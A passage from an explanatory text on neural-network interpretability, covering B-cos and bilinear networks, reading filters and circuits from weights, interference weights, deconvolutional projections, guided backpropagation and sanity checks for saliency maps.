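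The extra factor depends on the input, so a B-cos network still has a different effective matrix for each image. If the network has no bias terms, multiplying the image by that matrix gives exactly the network's output. A ReLU network has such a matrix too, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that its weights for a given input need not line up with anything in that input. In a B-cos network the weights do line up with the input, and a row of the matrix drawn in colour looks like the object in the image.

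In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested the pictures by arranging nine photographs of different classes in a grid. They measured how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the photograph of that class, which would be 11% by chance. A B-cos version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 90%. Integrated gradients, a common method for tracing an output to pixels, scored about 27% on the ordinary ResNet-50.

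The loss in accuracy varies widely. On CIFAR-10, as *B* rose from 1.25 to 2.5, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4%, but the pictures became clearer. On ImageNet, the B-cos ResNet-50 lost 0.2 percentage points with standard training and 1.4 with a longer schedule. ConvNeXt-Tiny lost 5.0 points and the smallest vision transformer lost 10.3, while large vision transformers lost less than one. For networks with standard training, the loss mostly disappeared when the ordinary versions also had no bias terms.

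The pictures can't be taken at face value, for two reasons. Weights that align with the input tend to resemble it, so a picture of a wheel partly reproduces the photograph. The pictures also leave out pixels that lower the unit's output. Alignment does not guarantee that a network uses sensible evidence, either. Some of the networks used the edges of the image to raise the scores of all classes at once, until the training targets were changed.

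B-cos networks also don't give a unit a single picture. For a unit that responds to bicycle wheels, Böhle and colleagues drew a separate effective filter for each of its top examples. Each filter was easy to recognise, and the unit's tolerance of changes in colour, size and pose is another example of learned invariance.

### Reading a changing filter from fixed weights

With B-cos networks one still has to run an image through the network before there is anything to draw. Bilinear layers avoid this. Such a layer computes two weighted sums of the same input and multiplies them together. With two pixels, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ as the sums, the response is

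$$(x_1 - x_2)(x_1 + x_2) = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = x_1^2 - x_2^2.$$

For the patch (3, 1), the effective filter is (3, −1) and the response is 8. For the patch (1, 2), the filter is (1, −2) and the response is −3. The filter changes with the patch, but the matrix in the middle is fixed, and multiplying it by any patch gives that patch's filter. Adding two products of this kind can also give *x*₁² + *x*₂², for which all patches of the same length give the same response, so a unit can have no single best input even when it is easy to tell from its weights what it computes.

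Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this to read trained networks. For each output, they split the fixed matrix *Q* into patterns *v*ᵢ (its eigenvectors), each with an importance *λ*ᵢ (its eigenvalue):

$$x^{\mathsf T} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

In a network for handwritten digits, each pattern is an image, and only a few matter. Keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two most important patterns detect the top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. The patterns that count against a 5 were harder to interpret. The patterns were clean only when the network was trained on images with added noise. Otherwise, they picked out stray pixels near the border.

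Pearce and colleagues also trained a network on a task with a known answer: recognising images similar to one particular "1" or to its negative. The weights gave one dominant pattern, which matched the target. In another test, they used the patterns to build masks that, when added to digits, made the network misread them. This result is better evidence than how the patterns look, because it shows that they affect the output.

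In small language models, bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU. After the same number of passes through the data, the prediction loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to reach the bilinear model's loss. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. When a finished model with 1.1 billion weights was converted to bilinear layers and briefly trained further, its loss was about 0.05 higher than before. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that a modified bilinear layer matches SwiGLU while keeping the readable structure.

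Depth is a bigger obstacle than accuracy. The digit network had only one bilinear layer. For a 28 by 28 image, one layer needs a table of about 300,000 distinct entries, one for each pair of pixels. Two layers multiply four pixels at a time, so the table needs about 16 billion entries. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues therefore read one layer at a time, using features found from data to interpret its inputs and outputs. Those models also have attention layers, which the method doesn't cover.

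*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the idea to language model activations, again using a structure that researchers can analyse from the weights alone. Weight-sparse training instead makes weights easier to read by setting most of them to zero.

### How much of the difficulty is due to pooling

Pooling accounts for all of the dependence on the input in the five-pixel network without ReLUs, but for only part of it in real networks. For the unit with 576 pooled inputs, the simple upper limit with max-pooling and ReLUs was about 10⁴⁰³ effective filters. If a larger stride replaces the pooling, each input is either on or off, and the limit falls to 2⁵⁷⁶, or about 10¹⁷³, which is still far too many filters to draw.

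In the all-convolutional network, which has no pooling, a single pattern was enough to draw filters that cover up to 19 pixels, but the higher layers were as hard to draw as they are with pooling. Transformers have the same difficulty without max-pooling. The original argument that pooling causes the difficulty is therefore correct about networks like AlexNet but too narrow, because any component whose matrix changes with the input can have the same effect.

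## Reading a deep filter from its weights

As argued above, no single array of pixel weights can give a deep filter's exact response to every image. It is still possible to approximate the filter with a picture or to describe its weights in terms other than pixels, and researchers have tried both.

### Adding up lower-layer filters

The simplest approximation is a weighted sum of the filters in the layer below. Suppose a second-layer unit has a weight of 3 on a first-layer filter that looks like a vertical stroke and a weight of 2 on one that looks like a horizontal stroke. Adding 3 times the first picture to 2 times the second gives a picture of both strokes, which looks like a corner if they meet at one end.

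In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2008) trained a deep belief network on natural images. This kind of network is a stack of layers that learns to model its inputs one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer learned edges, and the weighted sums for the second layer showed longer contours, corners and junctions. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to a third layer by building its pictures from weighted sums of the second-layer ones. The three layers appeared to detect edges, object parts and whole objects. This network used a probabilistic form of max-pooling, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

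Erhan and colleagues thought the method simple and efficient but had three objections. There is no clear way to decide how many lower-layer filters to include. Including only the strongest few can be misleading, because the unit also depends on the rest. And the sum leaves out the non-linear steps between the layers. They tested the method on a deep belief network trained on handwritten digits, using 100 filters per unit, a number they admitted was subjective. The sums were less sharp than the patterns that activation maximisation found for the same units, and showed only parts of them. They judged this by eye because they had no objective measure.

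They also showed how the sum relates to the gradient, which gives the change in a unit's response for a small change in each pixel. Their networks used a sigmoid, *σ*, a smooth step from 0 to 1, where newer ones use a ReLU. If *W* holds the first-layer filters and *v* holds the second-layer unit's weights on them, the response is *v*ᵀ*σ*(*Wx*), and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = v^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma(Wx)\,(1-\sigma(Wx))\big)\,W.$$

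The diagonal matrix holds the slope of each first-layer unit's sigmoid. The slope is 0.25 when the unit's input is 0, and close to zero when the unit is saturated (its output is near 0 or 1). If no first-layer unit is saturated, the gradient points roughly in the direction of *v*ᵀ*W*, the weighted sum of all the filters. Dropping the small entries of *v* then gives the kind of picture that Lee and colleagues drew.

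Saturation can change the result greatly. If an image gives the vertical-stroke filter an input of 0 and the horizontal one an input of 4, the filters' slopes are 0.25 and about 0.018. The gradient is then 0.75 times the vertical stroke plus 0.04 times the horizontal one. The weighted sum shows a corner, but for this image the unit is sensitive almost only to the vertical stroke.

With ReLUs, the diagonal matrix is the gate matrix from the effective filter. Without pooling, the full weighted sum is therefore the effective filter for an image that opens every gate, but such an image may not exist. For example, if one first-layer filter is the negative of another and neither has a bias, they can't both give a positive response at the same place.

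### Labelling the weights

*Visualizing Weights* argues for looking at hidden weights directly. It compares a network to a compiled computer program whose instructions are the weights, since they determine everything the network does. Neuroscientists would be delighted to know the strength of every connection in a brain. Researchers who study artificial networks already have the equivalent information but seldom look past the first layer.

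The article's methods were developed on InceptionV1, a photograph classifier that uses max-pooling. The quickest method uses non-negative matrix factorisation to compress a filter's many slices into three. It finds three groups of input channels and calculates how much each group contributes at each position of the filter. With the groups shown in red, green and blue, the filter becomes a small coloured tile. Clear shapes in the tile are a sign that training has produced some spatial structure. The tiles can also reveal patterns across a whole layer, such as the horizontal bands that fill the last few layers of networks that end in average pooling. But the colours stand for groups of channels, so a tile doesn't show what the filter responds to.

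The weights from one input channel to one unit form a small grid. The article shows this grid beside pictures of what the input channel and the unit each respond to, both made by activation maximisation. It compares this labelling to naming the variables in a decompiled program. One can also make a single picture for each position of the filter by combining all the input channels there. For a unit that responds to cars, these pictures show windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones.

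Labels avoid much of the trouble with pooling. A different switch may move a wheel by a few pixels, which changes the effective filter, but "wheels below windows" is still a correct description. However, each label is a single picture of a deep unit, so if an input channel responds to several different-looking things, its label may show only one of them. The combined pictures also can't show that one position responds to several very different things.

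Factorisation can also describe a family of units. InceptionV1 has several high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. The weights of six of them largely reduce to two factors, one made up of lower units that respond to fine texture and the other of lower units that respond to smooth areas. The six detectors arrange these factors differently in space. However, the network applies its ReLUs to units rather than factors, so the factors' effect on later layers is harder to work out. If each unit has its own factors, combining the results into an account of the whole network is also difficult.

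### Expanded weights and a boundary detector

Sometimes a simpler pattern is visible only in the weights across several layers, not in those between neighbouring layers. Expanded weights are the product of several layers' weights, with every non-linear step ignored or replaced by the closest linear one. For max-pooling, the natural replacement is average pooling. Unlike the sums of Lee and colleagues, expanded weights include every connection, and they can stop at any layer with labelled units instead of continuing down to the pixels.

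*Visualizing Weights* gives the example of a unit that detects a black-and-white centre, unit 208 in layer mixed3b. Its strongest inputs are five units that distinguish black-and-white from colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that these units together detect an absence of colour in the middle. Expanded weights are also useful for skipping over bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few. Units in these layers often respond to several unrelated things and are hard to label.

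The article's own example of failure is unit 345 of the same layer, a boundary detector. It responds where fine texture meets a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. It does this by combining high-low frequency detectors that face in opposite directions. In a simplified version, let *l* and *r* be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. One detector computes ReLU(*l* − *r*), its mirror image computes ReLU(*r* − *l*), and the boundary unit adds them:

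$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(l - r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(r - l) = |l - r|.$$

With texture only on the left, *l* = 1 and *r* = 0, and the response is 1. More texture on the left would raise it. With texture only on the right, the response is also 1, but adding texture on the left would lower it. The effective weights on (*l*, *r*) are (1, −1) in the first case and (−1, 1) in the second. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (*l* − *r*) + (*r* − *l*) = 0, so both expanded weights are zero.

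In InceptionV1, unit 89 of layer conv2d2 strongly influences the detectors that feed the boundary unit, but its expanded weights to the boundary unit largely cancel. The average-pooling filter of the five-pixel network also failed because opposite weights cancelled.

The article suggests finding the largest gradient that any input can produce between the two units. It also suggests taking the gradient for a particular image, or taking it for many images and sorting the results into a few typical cases, but both of these require going back to data. Adding up the positive and negative paths separately can give a warning from the weights alone. In the simplified boundary unit, the paths from *l* come to +1 and −1, which add up to zero but are very different from having no connection.

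The number of weights is another difficulty. The article mostly examines the largest ones and does not establish how much of a unit's behaviour depends on the many small ones. It mentions networks with few non-zero weights as a possible solution, but in 2021 it was unclear whether they would reveal anything about ordinary networks.

### Training a network to have few weights

Much of the recent work on reading weights uses language models. Like deep image networks, these have hidden units that take their input from other hidden units, though they have no filters sliding over an image. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

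They then looked for a circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest set of units and connections that could do the task. A pruning program froze as many units as possible at their average activation while keeping performance on the task good. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models of similar ability.

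One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the first layer, one unit detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues thought someone could probably work out this circuit without any data from the task. They were less hopeful about a circuit for counting nested brackets, whose six main channels have 283 connections.

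The bracket circuit provided a good test of their reading. It estimates how deeply the brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. The weights are readable, but finding the circuits still required data from each task.

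The pruning step may also produce circuits that the model doesn't use. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. As a check, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 units chose the right word more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units.

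Some units also changed their meaning when the rest of the model was frozen. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Drori replaced frozen units with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The post attributes the problems to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is a good idea.

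In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when a single weight matters instead of analysing circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules describing those places, such as "the word before is a speech verb". A rule passed only if it held at no more than half of all positions, restoring the weight only where the rule held undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

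| Model | Weights with a passing rule, on the text used to write it | Weights with a rule that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. For the dense models, nearly all the rules failed on new text, so a plausible description of a weight is unreliable until someone has tested it on new examples. Even in the sparse models, most weights had no short rule that worked. The method needs data both to find a weight's effects and to test the rule.

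### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary network

Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix of a trained network into a sum of simpler pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. The pieces are fixed, but each input needs only some of them. This selection resembles the switches and gates of an image network.

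The method trains the pieces so that each input needs as few of them as possible. Removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output. Training includes a search for the combination of removals that changes the output most. This guards against a mistake simpler pruning can make, which is to treat two important parts as useless because they cancel each other and removing both has no effect.

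Bushnaq and colleagues split a language model with 67 million weights into 38,912 pieces, of which only about 10,000 were used. On average, 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". But the account is far from complete. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search for harmful combinations also broke the decomposition completely.

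For attention layers, they calculated from the weights how strongly pairs of pieces interact at different distances in the text. One pair had a strong effect at short distances, which suggested that it directs attention to recent words. Removing one of the two pieces did greatly reduce attention to recent words, while removing most others changed little. The calculation still depended on some data, because they had trained the pieces on a large amount of text and needed real text to find out whether each piece is usually positive or negative.

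*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix *W* by a product *AB*, where most entries of *A* and *B* are zero. Each column of *A*, with the matching row of *B*, forms a new unit with only a few incoming and outgoing connections. One version makes *AB* as close as possible to *W* and needs no data at this stage. Another makes the outputs *hAB* and *hW* as close as possible for activations *h* recorded on real text.

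On one matrix of GPT-2 Small, with 75% of the connections removed, the version without data differed from the original weights by 37% and the version with data by 41%. Yet at high sparsity the version with data kept the model's predictions closer to the original. A weight matrix determines the response to every possible input, including directions that activations rarely take, and the version without data uses some of its limited connections for those directions.

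The method takes much less compute than sparse training, and Yan and colleagues also applied it to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model. The version that takes the least compute gets its units from the weights alone, but the researchers still used examples to find the units that matter for a task, and they worked out what units meant by reading the texts that activated them most.

### Large weights that do nothing

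It is natural to look at the largest weights first, but a large weight can be a side effect of how the network stores information. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Suppose a network has to pass three features through a layer that holds only two numbers. It can store them as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The weights from the three features going in to the three coming out are then

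$$W^{\mathsf T} W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer is meant to copy each feature, so only the weights of 1 are useful. The −0.5s are interference weights. If one feature is active, a ReLU removes the unwanted negative values and the copy is perfect, but if two are active, each comes out at half its proper strength.

Here one could ignore the smaller weights. But in a more realistic toy model, Olah and colleagues found that useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Training a second network from a different random start can help tell the two kinds apart. In a simpler version of the toy model, the useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

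Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such weights in a one-layer transformer. They multiplied out its 2.9 million weights into about 331 million expanded weights connecting words, positions, learned features and outputs. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh it, so it has about a thousandth of the effect of the most influential weights from "IN". That small effect makes the predictions worse.

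To find such weights, they measured how much each weight changed the output over roughly 537 million words and word parts. Removing the least influential 70% raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. This measure is a much better guide than a weight's size, but it requires data. It also leaves tens of millions of useful weights to read.

One feature in this model responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, as if it tracked how far along the text is. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two contributions add up to a roughly constant value. The weights therefore suggest an influence that is mostly absent, which is almost the reverse of the boundary detector, whose expanded weights hid a real one. Large weights are not always misleading, though. For a feature that responds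 to Chinese text, Turner and colleagues found that the largest weights pointed to the beginnings of Chinese characters, as one would expect.

Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse training is a straightforward way to ensure that a model has no interference weights, but it makes models very expensive to train.

### When the weights are enough

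The weights between neighbouring layers give the exact effect of one layer on the next. If a filter has a weight of 2 on a pooled value, raising that value by 1 raises the filter's sum by 2 for every image. Multiplying weights across several layers also gives an exact result, as long as every step in between is the same for all inputs. A bilinear layer's filters change with the input, but its fixed matrix describes them all. In these cases, we can work out how one unit affects another from the weights alone, even for inputs that no dataset contains.

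Expanded weights that pass through ReLUs or max-pooling are better treated as tentative evidence of what a filter detects, especially if large positive and negative paths cancel. A few well-chosen images can then show whether that reading is right. For the boundary detector, one image with texture on the left and another with texture on the right would show both effects.

Labels also need checking against activations. Gao and colleagues found that some units in their circuits kept the same meaning across all the training text and others didn't. The importance of a connection also depends on how often its input is active and on the values of the other inputs at the time. In the AlexNet example, a large weight on the red-strip filter means a higher value in that filter's feature map always raises the sum. But adding a red strip to a photograph changes many of the other 63 feature maps too,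 so we can't tell from the weights in that one slice whether the total goes up or down.

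## Tracing one activation back to the pixels

A filter's weights include all its connections, but they don't show which ones matter for a particular photograph. Running the photograph through the network determines this by fixing every switch and gate. One can then trace a single activation back to the pixels and draw the result, which is called a projection.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced individual activations back to the pixels in a photograph classifier much like AlexNet. They attached a "deconvolutional network" that performs the classifier's operations in reverse order. This network needs no training because it uses the classifier's own filters.

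### From an activation to a picture

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run an image forward through the network and record the switches in every max-pooling layer.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Rectify: set any negative numbers to zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters. Each value in a feature map stamps a copy of that map's filter onto the layer below, multiplied by the value. Where copies overlap, they add up.
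6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer down to the pixels, skipping step 3 where a layer has no pooling.

Step 4 is there because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a reconstructed feature map shouldn't contain one either. Steps 3 and 5 only approximately undo the forward pass, because unpooling can't recover the smaller values in each block and a transposed filter is not the original filter's inverse.

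In the five-pixel network, input A, [5, 1, 4, 0, 0], gives a response of 8. To trace it back, we multiply the second filter, [1, 1], by 8, which assigns 8 to each of the two pooled values. A's switches recorded *z*₁ and *z*₃, so unpooling gives [8, 0, 8, 0]. Rectification leaves this unchanged because none of the values are negative. Placing the edge filter [1, −1], multiplied by 8, at the first and third positions gives the projection [8, −8, 8, −8, 0].

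Input B, [5, 5, 3, 0, 0], gives a response of 5, and its switches recorded *z*₂ and *z*₃. Unpooling gives [0, 5, 5, 0]. Stamping the edge filter at those positions gives [0, 5, 0, −5, 0].

Both projections are the earlier effective filters multiplied by the response, because unpooling is the transpose of the selection matrix *P*(*s*). Starting from 1 instead of the response gives the same picture on a different scale, which makes comparisons easier.

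Zeiler and Fergus describe a projection as resembling a small piece of the image, with each structure weighted by how much it contributed to the activation. The projection doesn't copy the original pixel values. Pixels 2 and 4 of input A are 1 and 0, but both become −8 in the projection.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) asked which pixels of a photograph matter most for a class score, such as the score for "dog". If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show how much each pixel matters. For a deep network, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels provides such weights for small changes to one particular image.

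They computed the gradient by backpropagation, which is also used in training. At each pixel they took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels and drew the result as a "saliency map".

The deconvolutional procedure is nearly the same calculation as backpropagating the gradient. Both methods pass the backward signal through convolutions and max-pools in the same way, and they differ only at the ReLUs. In a network of convolutions, max-pools and ReLUs, the gradient is exactly the effective filter, so a method that uses any other rule at the ReLUs does not show the effective filter.

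Let *y* be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass, and *R* the signal that comes back to it from the layer above. The table gives three rules. Guided backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg and colleagues, combines the other two.

| Rule | Lets *R* through if | Result for input D |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | *y* > 0 | [1, −1, 0, 0, 0] |
| Deconvolutional | *R* > 0 | [1, −1, 1, −1, 0] |
| Guided backpropagation | *y* > 0 and *R* > 0 | [1, −1, 0, 0, 0] |

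In this example, the five-pixel network applies its ReLU after pooling, and input D is [5, 1, 1, 2, 4]. The differences are 4, 0, −1 and −2, so pooling keeps 4 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the response is 4.

In the backward pass, the second filter sends a 1 to each ReLU. Only the first gate is open, so the gradient and guided backpropagation both send a signal to *z*₁ alone. The deconvolutional rule ignores the gates and lets both signals through because both are positive. Its picture therefore has a second edge, a fall in brightness from pixel 3 to pixel 4, even though D gets brighter there and the right-hand block contributed nothing to the response.

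Guided backpropagation and the gradient give different results when a negative signal reaches an open gate. That can't happen in this network, because both weights of the second filter are positive. If the second filter is [1, −1] instead, the input [5, 1, 4, 3, 3] gives pooled values of 4 and 1, and a response of 3. The gradient is [1, −1, −1, 1, 0], and its dot product with the input is also 3. Guided backpropagation gives [1, −1, 0, 0, 0], which leaves out the edge that lowers the response.

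Springenberg and colleagues dropped the negative signals on purpose, because these come from units that lower the chosen activation. But the rule also removes some contributions that raise it. Two negative weights in a row have a positive effect, and guided backpropagation stops the signal after the first.

The two modified rules are attractive because they produce much clearer pictures, though a clearer picture isn't necessarily more accurate. In a footnote to the version published in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus mention that they also tried using the forward gates, which amounts to the gradient rule, and that the pictures were significantly less clear.

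### How much of the picture comes from the switches

In the five-pixel network, unpooling without the right switches can give the same result for A and B. If unpooling spreads each value evenly over its block, the result is the average-pooling filter from before, [0.5, 0, 0, 0, −0.5]. If it always uses the left-hand position, the result is [1, −1, 1, −1, 0], which is correct for A but puts the left edge one pixel too far left for B.

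These errors correspond to the blurring and jittering that Zeiler and colleagues saw in their 2011 switch experiment. Their four-layer network had learned without labels from 30 photographs in each class of Caltech-101, a collection of object pictures. To measure how much the reconstructions had degraded, they reconstructed the first-layer feature maps from layers 2, 3 and 4 and gave them to a standard classifier.

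Recognition declined most when the reconstruction also lost the record of which feature map each value came from. Averaging and centring were fair alternatives to test because other models of the time used them to rebuild images.

Other results show how much the deconvolutional rule depends on switches. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the projection for a photograph of a horse has many of the image's edges under max-pooling but no discernible structure under average pooling. Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their all-convolutional network after training, just to obtain switches. The deconvolutional rule failed completely without them, while guided backpropagation worked equally well either way.

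In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) compared eight combinations of rules for pooling and ReLUs. The image's edges appeared only if the backward pass set negative signals to zero. Replacing the recorded switches with the centre of each block made the pictures slightly less clear. When the backward pass also used the ReLU gates recorded in the forward pass, the pictures made with block centres were arguably crisper than ordinary deconvolutional pictures made with switches. Switches therefore matter most when the method has no other record of the image.

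Mahendran and Vedaldi also trained networks to rebuild a photograph from a classifier's output, with some of the classifier's switches or gates as extra information. The error was 36% lower with only the switches than with only the gates, and a further 15% lower with both. The switches and gates evidently hold a lot of information about the photograph, and they would be the same whichever unit one chose to draw.

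### Whether the picture shows the filter or the image

Zeiler and Fergus saw a sign of this problem when they tracked individual feature maps through training. At several stages, they projected each map's strongest activation back to the pixels. The picture sometimes changed abruptly because a different photograph now produced the strongest activation.

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether a projection describes the unit it starts from. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the switches and gates. They then projected the most active unit in a layer, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The three pictures should have looked different if projections described their units, but they barely differed, particularly in the deepest layers, under all three ReLU rules.

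The five-pixel network suggests why. Input A's switches select one edge at pixels 1 and 2 and another at pixels 3 and 4. A unit with weights [1, 2] would project to [1, −1, 2, −2, 0], and one with weights [3, 1] to [3, −3, 1, −1, 0]. The image determines where the edges are, while the unit affects how strong each one is. In a deep network, many paths carry signals to each first-layer position, so the differences in strength probably tend to even out too.

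Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a known fact about photographs. Any photograph can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase). Replacing the strengths with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original photograph recognisable. Switches similarly record where filters responded, not how strongly.

A projection of a unit's strongest example can still be useful. The choice of photograph already gives some information about the unit, and the projection can narrow that down to part of the photograph. But much of the information comes from the search for the photograph rather than the backward pass.

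Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed the rules in a network with random weights, which has no learned features to visualise. They proved that guided backpropagation still approximately reproduces the input image if there are enough filters.

A small example shows how. Take eight filters with two weights each: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and the negatives of these four. Together they add up to zero. But only four of them respond positively to the patch (2, 1), namely (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and these add up to (3, 1), which is roughly the same pattern as the patch. For a random filter *w* whose weights have standard deviation *c*, and a patch *y*, the exact average is

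$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|},$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the filter responds positively and zero otherwise. Adding up the filters with open gates thus brings back the patch.

Guided backpropagation does this because it passes only positive signals, and only through open gates. The gradient also uses the open gates, but in a random network its signals are as often negative as positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise. The deconvolutional rule keeps the positive signals but doesn't use the gates, so it adds up filters pointing in every direction, which also leaves noise.

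Adding max-pooling changes the deconvolutional picture because the largest value in a block is usually positive, so the switch usually sends the signal back to a position where the filter responded to the image. The switches then have much the same effect as the gates. Nie and colleagues tried this with a photograph of a tabby cat and a random network with 256 filters. The deconvolutional picture was noise until they added max-pooling, which made the cat recognisable.

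Max-pooling makes a deep filter harder to draw as a single picture. It also carries the structure of the photograph into the deconvolutional projection, which makes the projection look convincing, so a clear projection is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

Filter size also matters. A small filter has few weights, so a few hundred random filters are enough to rebuild each patch. In a fully connected network, each unit has a weight for every pixel, and even guided backpropagation produced noise with 4,096 hidden units. On smaller images, 70,000 hidden units still produced a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

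The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, whose weights are not random. Nie and colleagues argue that in trained networks the modified rules recover part of the image. Patches without edges, for instance, tend not to activate any first-layer filter, so they disappear from the picture. In VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, keeping the trained convolutional layers but randomising every layer after them hardly changed the guided picture, so the layers that combine features into classes had little effect on it.

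For each of 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues also drew pictures for two randomly chosen classes. The two pictures differed much more with the gradient than with guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional rule. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient picture changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

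This seems to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that even the gradient depended little on the chosen unit. But they compared pictures by eye, while Nie and colleagues measured the distance between them pixel by pixel. Two noisy maps can highlight the same object and still be far apart by that measure. The gradient probably contains information about the class in a form that is hard to see.

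### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this concern into a general test. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared each resulting map with the original.

Randomising the weights changed the gradient maps but not the guided backpropagation maps on any of the networks tested, even when every weight was random. The gradient maps also changed substantially when networks were trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided backpropagation on a network trained this way still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

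The damage was hard to detect by looking at the maps. Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although their positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

The test has become common. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tried that don't modify the gradient were sensitive to randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the test to check the maps of a new vision transformer, which changed a great deal under randomisation. But there are two serious objections to treating the test's result as conclusive.

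Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that most ImageNet photographs contain one centred object that matches the label. A correct map of a trained network would highlight that object, and so might a map of a random network. With such images, the two maps can therefore agree even if the method depends on the weights.

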